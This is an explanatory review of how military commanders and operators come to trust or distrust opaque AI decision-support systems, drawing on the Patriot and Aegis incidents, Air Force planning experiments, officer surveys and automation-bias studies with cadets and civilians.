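# Military trust in opaque AI systems: commanders, operators and the interfaces they use

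## What it means to trust a machine in a chain of command

A military decision-support system is software that offers an assessment or a recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists military uses that include telling friendly units from hostile ones, routing forces, allocating supplies and deciding which casualties to treat first. Some of this technology is decades old. The Aegis combat system on US Navy ships and the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries track aircraft and label them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that, under defined conditions, both can also engage a target without a person firing each shot.

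Aegis and Patriot classify aircraft by criteria that people wrote down, while newer systems, including the US military's Maven Smart System, use models that learned from examples. Nobody, including the people who built it, can fully trace how such a model turns its inputs into outputs, so engineers call it a black box, or an opaque model. An officer who acts on its output depends on something she cannot inspect, and on everyone in the chain of command who handled that output before it reached her. Researchers have a vocabulary for this kind of dependence, most of it older than the current models. It is useful because people use "trust" to mean several different things in everyday speech.

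### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system when a wrong result would have bad consequences. Reliance is a behaviour, what the person does with the system's output. Trustworthiness is how well the system does its job. In *Trust in automation*, a much-cited review, Lee and See (2004) noticed that researchers were using "trust" for beliefs, intentions and actions alike, and proposed a sequence to separate them. A person's beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

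How much operators trust a system often doesn't match how much they rely on it. An operator may trust an automatic mode but have no time to switch it on. Another may doubt a system and have to use it anyway, a possibility that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) also raises. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but turned to the AI more, because it was easy to reach and let them stay anonymous. Soldiers have a stronger reason than convenience to use a system they doubt, because they can be ordered to. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that US Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode for Patriot. A sceptical crew could well have relied on the machine as heavily as a trusting one, so a questionnaire about trust is weak evidence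 of what a crew will do.

Calibrated trust matches how often the system is right under the conditions at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add that trust should vary with the system's performance across functions and situations. A hypothetical model might identify vehicles correctly 95 times in 100 in desert daylight but 60 times in 100 in snow. An operator who expects it to be right about 75 times in 100 in all weather may be close to the average, but would trust it too little in the desert and too much in the snow.

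Even someone whose trust is perfectly calibrated can't tell from the error rate whether a particular recommendation is wrong, though the rate helps her decide how much checking is worthwhile. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and they count reliance as appropriate only when the person can tell correct advice from incorrect. By that definition, someone who accepts everything the invented model produces in the desert will be right 95 per cent of the time and over-rely on it the other 5 per cent. There is little evidence on whether specialists are better at spotting incorrect advice, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

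### Following bad output and refusing good output

Automation bias means following a machine's output when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The first is an error of commission, and a well-known military example involves the Patriot air defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the engagement of a track that the machine had misidentified. They blame training based on rote drills, guidance that favoured the automatic mode and the memory of Patriot's success in 1991. In a paper that Breaking Defense quotes, John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, concluded that when a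 crew lacks proper training, the machine is in effect running without human control.

Bias is probably not the whole explanation. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, also found fault with Patriot's displays, software and operating protocols. A crew given a false label and very little time might have fired regardless of how much it trusted the machine.

Errors of omission leave less of a trace, but a laboratory study for the US Army provides a clear example. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), eight military and eight civilian participants searched a virtual landscape for tanks, soldiers and mines. An arrow pointed to every tank but to none of the soldiers. Occasionally a nuclear device appeared near a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to it, although the instructions gave it priority over everything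 else. Participants found 72 per cent of the devices that appeared with an uncued soldier and 53 per cent of those that appeared with a cued tank. The arrows helped participants find the tanks faster but drew their attention away from the devices.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the effect does not always appear. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) tested 40 active-duty soldiers and found that highlighting an approaching figure made little difference to how well they noticed a civilian in a nearby window.

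Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a machine's correct output because it comes from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the USS Vincennes as an example. In 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Its Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. It is doubtful whether this was aversion. In the 2024 account, which Lauren Kahn also co-wrote, the crew apparently failed to recognise the information, which is different from seeing it and rejecting it. The ship was also fighting Iranian vessels at the time. "Under-reliance" is a safer description because it says only that the correct output was available and the people deciding did not use it. Their motive is much harder to establish.

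### Performance trust and moral trust

People who say they trust a targeting system may trust it to do different things. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) describe a questionnaire designed to identify what people trust a machine to do. They began by asking people to place 62 trust-related words on a scale between trust in an agent's ability to complete a task and trust that it will not put you at risk. They expected the words to form two clusters but found four: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust, and the last two make up moral trust. A later version of the questionnaire adds benevolence to moral trust.

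The evidence for the four-way split is weaker than for the two-way one. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle (2019) tested the scale on 798 people and found that the answers best fitted the two broad groups. It is also odd to ask whether a machine is sincere, and the questionnaire allows for this with a "Does Not Fit" option. People choose it more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items.

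Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, applies the division to war. He imagines an AI system that capably and reliably locates enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but never takes into account whether civilians are nearby. It scores well on performance and badly on ethics. A second system strikes less reliably because its designers made it hold back when the likely harm to civilians is high. Wood thinks it is a mistake to ask which is more trustworthy, since the answer depends on what the user needs. A unit fighting another army might trust a highly lethal drone that a peacekeeping force would find useless or worse.

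The first system's failure to account for civilians seems to be poor performance at a properly stated task, because if the job is "strike lawful targets only", the system can't do it. This makes the example more useful in practice, since a test that counts only vehicles hit measures the wrong job, and such a system will score well on it.

### Why a trained model is opaque

Aegis can classify a radar track as friend, unknown or hostile from its location, speed and course, and from its reply to an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If the label is wrong, an engineer can check the conditions and find the one that produced it. People can then debate whether the rule is a good one and change it.

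A neural network is a very long formula and contains no such list. An image enters as numbers, each layer of the network multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer, and the last layer yields a label. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights and, for each example, adjusts them slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough adjustments, the formula can distinguish rocket launchers from lorries. Nobody chose the weights, and usually no single weight stands for anything like "has a launch rail". An engineer can print them all and still not know whether the model responds to the rail or to the muddy ground on which launchers happened to stand in the training pictures. A language model is a similar formula, usually far larger, that predicts the next piece of text. It will give reasons when asked,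 but the same formula produces those reasons, and they need not describe the calculation behind the recommendation.

A user may be unable to see a system's input data as well as the model's workings, and the data can be just as obscure in old systems as in new ones. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote, warned Aegis crews that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning, and told them to assume an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. Even a rule this easy to read can lead a crew to label a contact hostile because IFF equipment is broken. The user may also lack the test record, which shows how often the system was right, over what terrain, against what decoys and in which version of the software. A contractor or test office may hold that record where the operator can't see it. ARI wants systems certified before contracts are awarded, partly so that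 the military and Congress share evidence about where a system is likely to fail.

An armed force can choose to show its people an AI system's inputs and test record, but it cannot choose to make the model's weights legible. Lee and See name three grounds for trust: what a machine has done (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). An opaque model removes most of the second. Wood argues that trust is still possible, since people trust one another and military dogs without being able to observe their thinking, and he would have personnel act as "handlers" of such systems. He says that an opaque system that worked as intended across very many test conditions would earn trust in its capability and reliability. This is reasonable, but the argument depends almost entirely on the tests, so it gives little reason for trust to a user who has never seen the results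 or who is working in conditions that the testers did not try.

### One recommendation, from sensor to commander

Suppose a drone films a road at dusk and a model labels a tarpaulin-covered lorry as a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.91. Poor light, dust and video compression removed detail from the picture before the model received it. The score means a 91 per cent chance that the label is right only if somebody has compared earlier scores with what was actually on the ground in similar conditions.

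Good test figures can mislead too when the target is rare. Suppose the model detects 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless vehicles. Among 1,000 vehicles, five of them launchers, it will flag four or five launchers and about ten harmless vehicles, so roughly two flags in three are false. An analyst who knows only the 90 per cent figure cannot work out what share of flags are false.

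The score then appears on a screen, perhaps reduced to a red symbol and the words "high confidence". Beside it is a report of an intercepted radio call. If that call was the reason for sending the drone to this road, the two items are not fully independent evidence, but a viewer can't tell that from the symbol. People handle the recommendation from this point on.

| Person | Can check | Cannot check |
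|---|---|---|
| Analyst (the operator in this case) | The picture, earlier footage, whether a separate source agrees | Why the model chose the label; often, what it learned from and how it performed in tests at dusk |
| Legal adviser | Whether striking a launcher here, with this weapon and this estimate of civilians nearby, would be lawful | Whether the object is a launcher, unless the adviser goes back to the footage |
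| Commander | Whether the strike fits the mission and the rules of engagement, what the staff did to confirm it, whether to wait for another pass | The picture and the score, unless someone brings them; whatever the analyst could not check |

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before it happens. Formally, that person is the commander, but only the analyst in this chain routinely compares the machine's output with the picture it came from. The adviser and the commander mostly work from a description. If the analyst passed the label along without examining it, approval by the adviser and commander gives it more authority but adds no evidence about the lorry.

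Whether a person must approve each engagement can also depend on the system's mode. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot picks out and ranks threats, and the user decides whether to engage them. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its set parameters unless someone stops it, so a person can veto an engagement but no longer has to approve it. Even where approval is required, repetition can lead people to give it without thinking. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical treatment machine that stopped so often, and explained its errors so poorly, that operators got used to pressing P to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted it several times in a row and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

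## Why commanders and operators hesitate

People across the US military already use AI for office work. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) puts the number of people using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI site, at 1.5 million. An officer who drafts memos with a chatbot may still hesitate to strike a lorry that a model has labelled a rocket launcher. Officers have several reasons to hesitate, some much better than others.

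### When the world stops resembling the training data

Models tend to fail on data unlike their training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) calls this a context shift and gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead pictures. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. An example with invented numbers shows why the model fails and why operators can't tell from the score on the screen.

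Suppose the model measures how brown and how smooth the ground around a building is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Houston pictures, floodwater is brown and smooth, while dry ground is mostly lawn or tarmac. Car parks are smooth too, so brownness is the better clue, and training gives it more weight. The trained model calculates 6 × brownness + 2 × smoothness − 4, then uses a standard formula, the logistic function, to convert the result into a score between 0 and 1.

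| Building | Brownness | Smoothness | Result | Score for "flooded" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded house in Houston | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Dry house in Houston | 0.1 | 0.3 | −2.8 | 0.06 |
| Dry German farmhouse beside a ploughed field | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Russian house standing in grey meltwater | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.6 | 0.17 |

The model gets both Houston houses right and the other two wrong. Its formula has no term for how familiar a picture is, so a ploughed field can score 0.90 as easily as a flooded street. A real network is far larger, but its score also comes from weights fitted to the training pictures. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar pictures, but they also have to test that check on unfamiliar pictures.

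The US Air Force met this problem in 2021 with an experimental target-recognition program. The program had done well with a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson puts its accuracy at about 25 per cent and its confidence at 90 per cent. An officer who believed the confidence figure would have expected about 10 errors in every 100 answers but got about 75. Simpson gave round numbers from one test. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so his account doesn't show which reduced the accuracy.

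Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Analysts presumably do worse in those conditions too, so a fair comparison would use their accuracy on the same images.

In war, a good test record is a weaker guide to how a model will perform, because the enemy deliberately creates unfamiliar conditions with concealment, decoys and false data. Civilian models usually meet such conditions by accident. Probasco and colleagues mention models of shopping and traffic that began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. If the enemy discovers that a model misses vehicles under wet netting, it will hide as many vehicles as it can that way, and the average accuracy from the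 tests will no longer apply. This is a sound basis for hesitation, but it gives an officer little reason to doubt a model in conditions that testers have tried and the enemy can't easily change.

### Scarce, skewed and ageing data

More training data would help, but it is harder for armed forces to collect than for driverless-car developers. Armed forces have a great deal of overhead imagery but much less from other angles, and Russian or Chinese air-defence missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians. Probasco and colleagues add that an enemy works hardest to hide its rarest and most valuable equipment. Data on friendly forces also have gaps because some units have poor communications, and one busy sensor can fill the record with reports from a single area.

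Data also go out of date, and faster in a war. In *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026), a former senior military official says that after about two weeks of fighting, a force is working through its prepared target list and commanders start demanding new targets. Analysts have presumably had less time to study these, so the pressure to use a model's suggestions may be greatest when they are based on the least data.

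Developers can fill some of the gaps in their data with artificial pictures and simulations. This works best for objects such as tanks and missiles, because engineers understand the physics and can compare the simulation with the real object. It works much less well for political questions. A model that forecasts uprisings has at most a few hundred past cases to learn from, and no physical law connects a population's mood to what it does next. Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. Thousands of tosses can show that a coin is fair without helping anyone predict the next toss, and an enemy's next move is partly unpredictable in the same way.

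An officer therefore has better grounds for doubting an AI forecast of unrest than for doubting an AI system's identification of a tank. However, Probasco and colleagues cite a review which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, had ever been adequately validated, and commanders have used such models anyway. An officer who rejects an AI forecast for lack of data should be equally skeptical of older campaign models and colleagues' hunches.

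### Errors that look like competent work

In 2025 the Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software companies' AI tools and human staff worked on the same planning problems. In the second round, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the AI tools generated ten courses of action (candidate plans) in about eight seconds, while human staff using traditional methods took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI plans had subtle faults and would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

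A human planner who forgets the weather often gives other signs of inexperience, such as an untidy plan or hesitation under questioning, which senior officers spend years learning to notice. Software can lay out a bad plan as neatly as a good one, so the reviewer has to examine the substance. In this case, that takes someone who knows how cloud affects an infrared seeker. Language models can make the review harder by generating a made-up justification that fits what the reader expected.

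The volume of AI recommendations adds to the difficulty. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. It also mentions a case in which 70 per cent of recommendations were valid. At that rate, 1,800 of 6,000 plans would be bad. A commander would see only a handful of the plans, but about the same share of those would be bad unless the selection process was better than chance.

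None of this means that the machine's plans are worse overall. The Air Force rated the software's accuracy as on a par with human performance after only two weeks of development, and reported that one adjustment would have raised the 70 per cent figure to more than 90. Developers can correct software faster than a staff college can retrain officers. But one omission in the software can spoil thousands of plans in the same way, whereas human planners would probably make a variety of mistakes. Officers are therefore right to think that machine plans need a different kind of checking.

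### The AI-command dilemma

An officer may also hesitate because a plan looks wrong to her, even if it is excellent. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) begins with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which Ulysses Grant left his supply lines and marched his army deep into enemy territory to attack the city from behind. William Sherman, an able general, predicted defeat, but he followed orders and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to propose plans that look as reckless to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman. A commander could follow a recommendation she doesn't understand, or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who follows his own AI's advice. Hill and Blair call this the AI-command dilemma.

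Some argue that AI will far surpass people at strategy in some domains. They expect its most creative ideas to be the hardest to understand, and say commanders can't count on its explanations to make those ideas clear. Their main evidence comes from games. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that experts at first took for a mistake but that proved pivotal.

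Whether a commander should reject a machine's plan because it looks wrong depends partly on how often such plans turn out to be good. Suppose a machine produces 100 plans, of which 90 are good. Experienced staff think 12 of the 100 look wrong, and of those 12, two are brilliant and ten are bad. A commander who rejects all 12 is right ten times out of 12, even though 90 per cent of the machine's plans are good. Rejecting them all could still be a mistake if a brilliant plan would win the campaign and a bad one would do little harm. To choose well, she needs to know how the machine's strange-looking plans have turned out in the past, which she can't work out from its overall success rate.

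A Go program can build such a record because the rules are fixed, every game has a winner and the program can play itself millions of times. War has no simulator of comparable accuracy. Vicksburg is also a selected example, because people remember Grant's gamble for its success. Sherman knew Grant, too, so he had some basis for trusting him.

The dilemma is less severe when staff can check the surprising part of a plan. If a plan looks odd because it relies on a bridge that everyone believed was down, staff can send a drone to look. The dilemma is harder when a plan depends on how the enemy will react. Hesitation seems reasonable in those cases, and a commander under time pressure may have no good way to resolve it. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed their decisions by questioning the AI's logic.

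Their remedy comes from the artillery, where a mission proceeds only if independently calculated firing data agree. Several separately developed AIs would work on the same problem. Only recommendations they agreed on would reach the commander without further scrutiny, and a human would review any disagreement. If three systems each erred one time in ten, independently, all three would be wrong only once in a thousand. If they all failed on the same cases, the figure would be one in ten. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn of this kind of "algorithmic monoculture", in which people lose the variety of thinking that lets them notice what shared models miss. Scarce military data increase the risk, because rival developers may have to train on the same few pictures.

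Cross-checking should catch many ordinary errors, but it suits the dilemma less well. A plan as unorthodox as Grant's might come from only one system, and the others would then vote it down or send it to a human who, like Sherman, thinks it reckless.

### Answering for a decision without knowing its grounds

Some commanders would hesitate to use a model even if it had passed every test, because they are accountable for the result. They would have to defend a decision without being able to explain what the model's recommendation was based on.

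People who raise this objection in its simplest form hold AI to a stricter standard than anything else in a headquarters. Commanders already act on radar tracks they couldn't explain and on intelligence reports whose sources they may never learn. As Wood argues, a good test record can justify relying on an opaque model too.

Unlike a test record, however, which is about lorries in general, an analyst can answer questions about this particular lorry, including what she was unsure of, and her superiors can hold her to her answers. Wood also points out that uncertainty about how a weapon will function can affect which uses of it are permissible. So when the output leads to a strike, a commander who can't predict the system's behaviour has a legal and moral problem as well as a practical one.

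The Pentagon's rules give commanders limited help with opaque AI systems. Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, covers fully and semi-autonomous systems, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

### What senior officers weigh

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, has tried to measure which of these concerns matter most to future senior commanders. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the US military draws its generals and admirals. He first reported the results in *Trust but verify* (2024) and gave a full statistical account in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Both use the same survey, so the later article is not a replication.

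The survey was a conjoint experiment. Lushenko described an imaginary system, used by the US Army in a large war against a peer adversary, and asked officers for a single trust rating. Asking them directly whether they care about civilian deaths would have encouraged them to give the respectable answer. Software chose each feature of the system at random, so one profile might describe a highly precise, fully autonomous strike system under no regulation, and the next might differ in every respect. Because of this random choice, the very precise systems and the less precise ones were similar on average in everything except precision. The difference between the two groups' average ratings is therefore the effect of precision.

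Each officer rated nine profiles from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, for a total of more than 800 ratings. Systems with the highest precision averaged 0.70 and those with the lowest averaged 0.59, a difference of 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original scale.

He varied nine features. The four technical ones were the platform, purpose, precision and degree of autonomy. The three about effectiveness were civilian deaths, soldiers saved and contribution to the mission. The other two were the regulation in force and which other country had adopted the technology.

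| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level against 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum against moderate | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International against none | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | Full against mixed human and machine control | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection against strikes | +0.07 |
| Mission | High contribution against medium | +0.05 |
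| Platform; other adopters | Various | No clear effect |

Civilian deaths mattered far more than anything else in the table. The officers wanted some regulation but showed little preference between international rules, under which average trust was 0.67, and American ones, under which it was 0.66. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, even though this difference was not statistically significant.

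The officers in Lushenko's study seem closer to conditional acceptance than to refusal, although he describes them as sceptical. Most of the trust averages he reports are above the midpoint of 0.5, and even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59. Trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian deaths. The officers were also warier of particular combinations, and making a strike system fully autonomous lowered trust by 0.12.

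Lushenko acknowledges in his 2024 account that the survey used a convenience sample of officers and can't reproduce the stress of a crisis. The profiles also gave the number of civilians who had died, which a commander can't know when deciding whether to use a system. The 2026 article applies the findings to AI advice on strategic decisions, although the survey's scenario described Army forces using a new technology. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, but the survey didn't test this. It also didn't vary whether officers could see how the system worked, so the results can't show how much opacity itself deters them.

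In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate ones, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. Perhaps the senior officers had learned caution from experience or were resistant to change. The two groups differ in too many ways for the survey to show which explanation is right.

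### Hesitation as institutional habit

Some critics think much of the caution is habit. The title of Stassis (2026), *'Let the AI do it'*, comes from a comparison of machines with human operators by Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary. Lushenko cites the political scientist Stephen Rosen's point that military organisations are conservative about new technology, especially when it threatens their cultures and missions. He also cites T. X. Hammes and Riesen, who argue that armed forces have a duty to use AI to reduce civilian casualties. If the machine is right more often than the staff, people die when officers delay needlessly or overrule correct recommendations.

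The third DASH experiment provides the strongest figures for this view. *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of those made by American, British and Canadian personnel. The humans took about 19 minutes, and the AI tools were up to 90 per cent faster. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, had been sceptical about using such technology in decision-making but was persuaded by working with it.

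The comparison makes the machine look somewhat better than it is. The 97 per cent figure is for the best of six tools, while the 48 per cent figure covers the human plans generally. The winning company had reorganised the briefing data so that its software could process them. The organisers deliberately put the humans under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use. Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is large, and real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress.

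Refusing these tools also means using more people for the same work. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The reduction in staff doesn't show that the targets were better chosen.

Ukraine's experience suggests that caution about military AI is not mostly habit. Someone who had spoken to several branches of its armed forces told GZERO Media that the country had no regulation limiting military AI, because it needed whatever would work against Russia. Even so, the branches said that they didn't yet trust the technology and kept humans in the loop. An army fighting for its country's survival, with no such regulation to follow, has a strong incentive to drop a useless habit.

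Critics of this hesitation are most convincing when a machine has outperformed people in a test of the same job under realistic conditions. A commander then needs a better reason than unfamiliarity to refuse its help. The critics are less convincing about recognising objects in bad weather, where analysts have good reason to check again, given Maven's record.

### Hesitation that evidence could remove

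One officer in Lushenko's survey wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." A good enough test result might satisfy the first officer but not the second.

Most of the reasons for hesitating can be tested. Testers can try a model in snow, from new angles and against people whose job is to fool it. They can compare its plans with those of a rested and properly trained staff, and record how the plans that experts would have rejected turn out. Some doubt will remain, because nobody can test a model against tricks the enemy has not yet invented. That doubt is still about performance, and it should shrink or grow as results come in from the field.

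The survey also contains slight evidence of a different kind of hesitation, based on responsibility. Lushenko varied precision and autonomy independently, so the 0.09 drop for full autonomy is an average that includes the most precise systems. Some officers may have disbelieved the stated precision. Others objected in principle, including one who wrote that AI should not make the final go or no-go decision.

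A commander's responsibility is a reason not to let the machine decide, but it gives her no reason to ignore its recommendations. She is also responsible for an attack she failed to prevent because she dismissed a correct warning. Her responsibility entitles her to ask for the test record and to insist on enough time and authority to reject a recommendation, but it can't justify rejecting recommendations by default. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new permissions and doctrine as well as training. Permissions and doctrine can settle who may rely on which system, for what purpose, and who is responsible when it is wrong. A higher accuracy score can inform those decisions, but someone with the authority still has to make them.

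## How soldiers respond to machine advice in experiments

Lushenko asked officers how far they would trust an imaginary system, which doesn't show what they would do if a real one contradicted them. Other researchers have given cadets, soldiers and civilians a task, offered them advice and recorded whether they changed their answers. The results seem contradictory at first. In one experiment people deferred to a machine in most disagreements, and in another the machine's labels made no detectable difference. Some published percentages are also hard to compare because they have different denominators, but simple arithmetic helps with both problems.

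### What following advice is worth

Suppose an operator labels 1,000 vehicles as friendly or hostile and gets 80 per cent right, while a machine gets 90 per cent right. If their errors are independent, the machine is no more likely to fail on the vehicles she mislabels than on any others. Both then label 720 vehicles correctly (0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000) and both mislabel 20. They disagree about the remaining 260, of which the machine gets 180 right and the operator 80.

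Only the disagreements can change her score, because there are just two possible labels and she has no reason to switch when the machine agrees with her. Let c be the share of correct contradictions that she follows, and w the share of wrong contradictions that she follows. The number of vehicles she ends up labelling correctly is:

720 + 180c + 80(1 − w)

The table compares four ways of treating the machine's contradictions. The last column repeats the calculation for a machine that is right only 60 per cent of the time, which changes the formula to 480 + 120c + 320(1 − w).

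| What the operator does when contradicted | c | w | Correct with 90% machine | Correct with 60% machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Always follows | 1 | 1 | 900 | 600 |
| Follows only when the machine is right | 1 | 0 | 980 | 920 |
| Rarely follows | 0.10 | 0.08 | about 812 | about 786 |

With the better machine, an operator who rarely follows advice gets 88 fewer vehicles right than a colleague who always follows it. She resists bad advice well, but that can help her in only 80 cases, while resisting good advice can hurt her in 180. If she never followed wrong advice, she would get about six more vehicles right. If she followed half of the correct advice instead of a tenth, she would get 72 more right. With the worse machine, always following advice does serious harm, while rarely following it does little.

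The sum counts all mistakes equally, but an armed force would not. Labelling a friendly vehicle hostile can kill its crew, and a unit might accept several missed enemies to avoid that. The sum also assumes that the operator and the machine make errors independently, which is optimistic because dust and darkness make vehicles harder for both to identify. In the extreme case, all 100 of the machine's errors would be among the operator's 200. The machine would then be right about all 100 vehicles on which they disagreed, and she could do no better than to follow its advice every time.

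Researchers who set the task and know the answers can calculate c and w, but an operator in the field can't, because she doesn't know which contradictions are correct.

### A curve from nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment on 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Most people had little experience of AI chatbots at the time, so the findings about public familiarity with AI are now partly out of date. The experiment's design is still useful, and the West Point study described below reused it.

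Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, and practised five times with feedback. They then had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten aircraft in partly obscured pictures. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied which adviser was named, whether it was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training" or to be still in training, and whether its advice was right.

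Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to be the most prone to automation bias. This would fit the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding because they don't know enough to see its limits. The researchers combined each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single index. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

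They interpret the curve as a shift from slight aversion to over-reliance and then to something more balanced. But the curve shows how often people switched, regardless of whether the advice was right, so a fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that the best-informed people rejected more bad advice, more good advice or both.

Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. As their AI background increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake rather than spoiled a right answer rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent. This suggests that a background in AI helps people tell good advice from bad, at least when they are unsure of themselves. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI knowledge correctly, so we can learn very little from the results at the top of the AI-background scale.

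Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Participants also took some account of how well tested the adviser was, but mainly if they already viewed AI fairly favourably, and those with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to the description. This suggests that a test certificate may do little to win over sceptics, although a sentence in a survey is a much weaker signal than a record that an operator can inspect.

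### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Kahn and colleagues had reasons to expect either more or less automation bias in cadets than in civilians. Officers who expect to fight at high speed might hand too many decisions to a machine, but military training and West Point's teaching about AI might make them more careful. Either way, Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to reject correct advice less often than civilians would.

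The main comparison covers only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide.

| Outcome with AI advice, easier rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Refused correct advice, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
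| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, by either measure. The 3.9 and 8.3 per cent figures describe much the same errors. The lower figure divides 20 errors by all 516 of the cadets' rounds, which makes the cadets look safer than they were because the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When the machine was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about one time in twelve (8.3 per cent).

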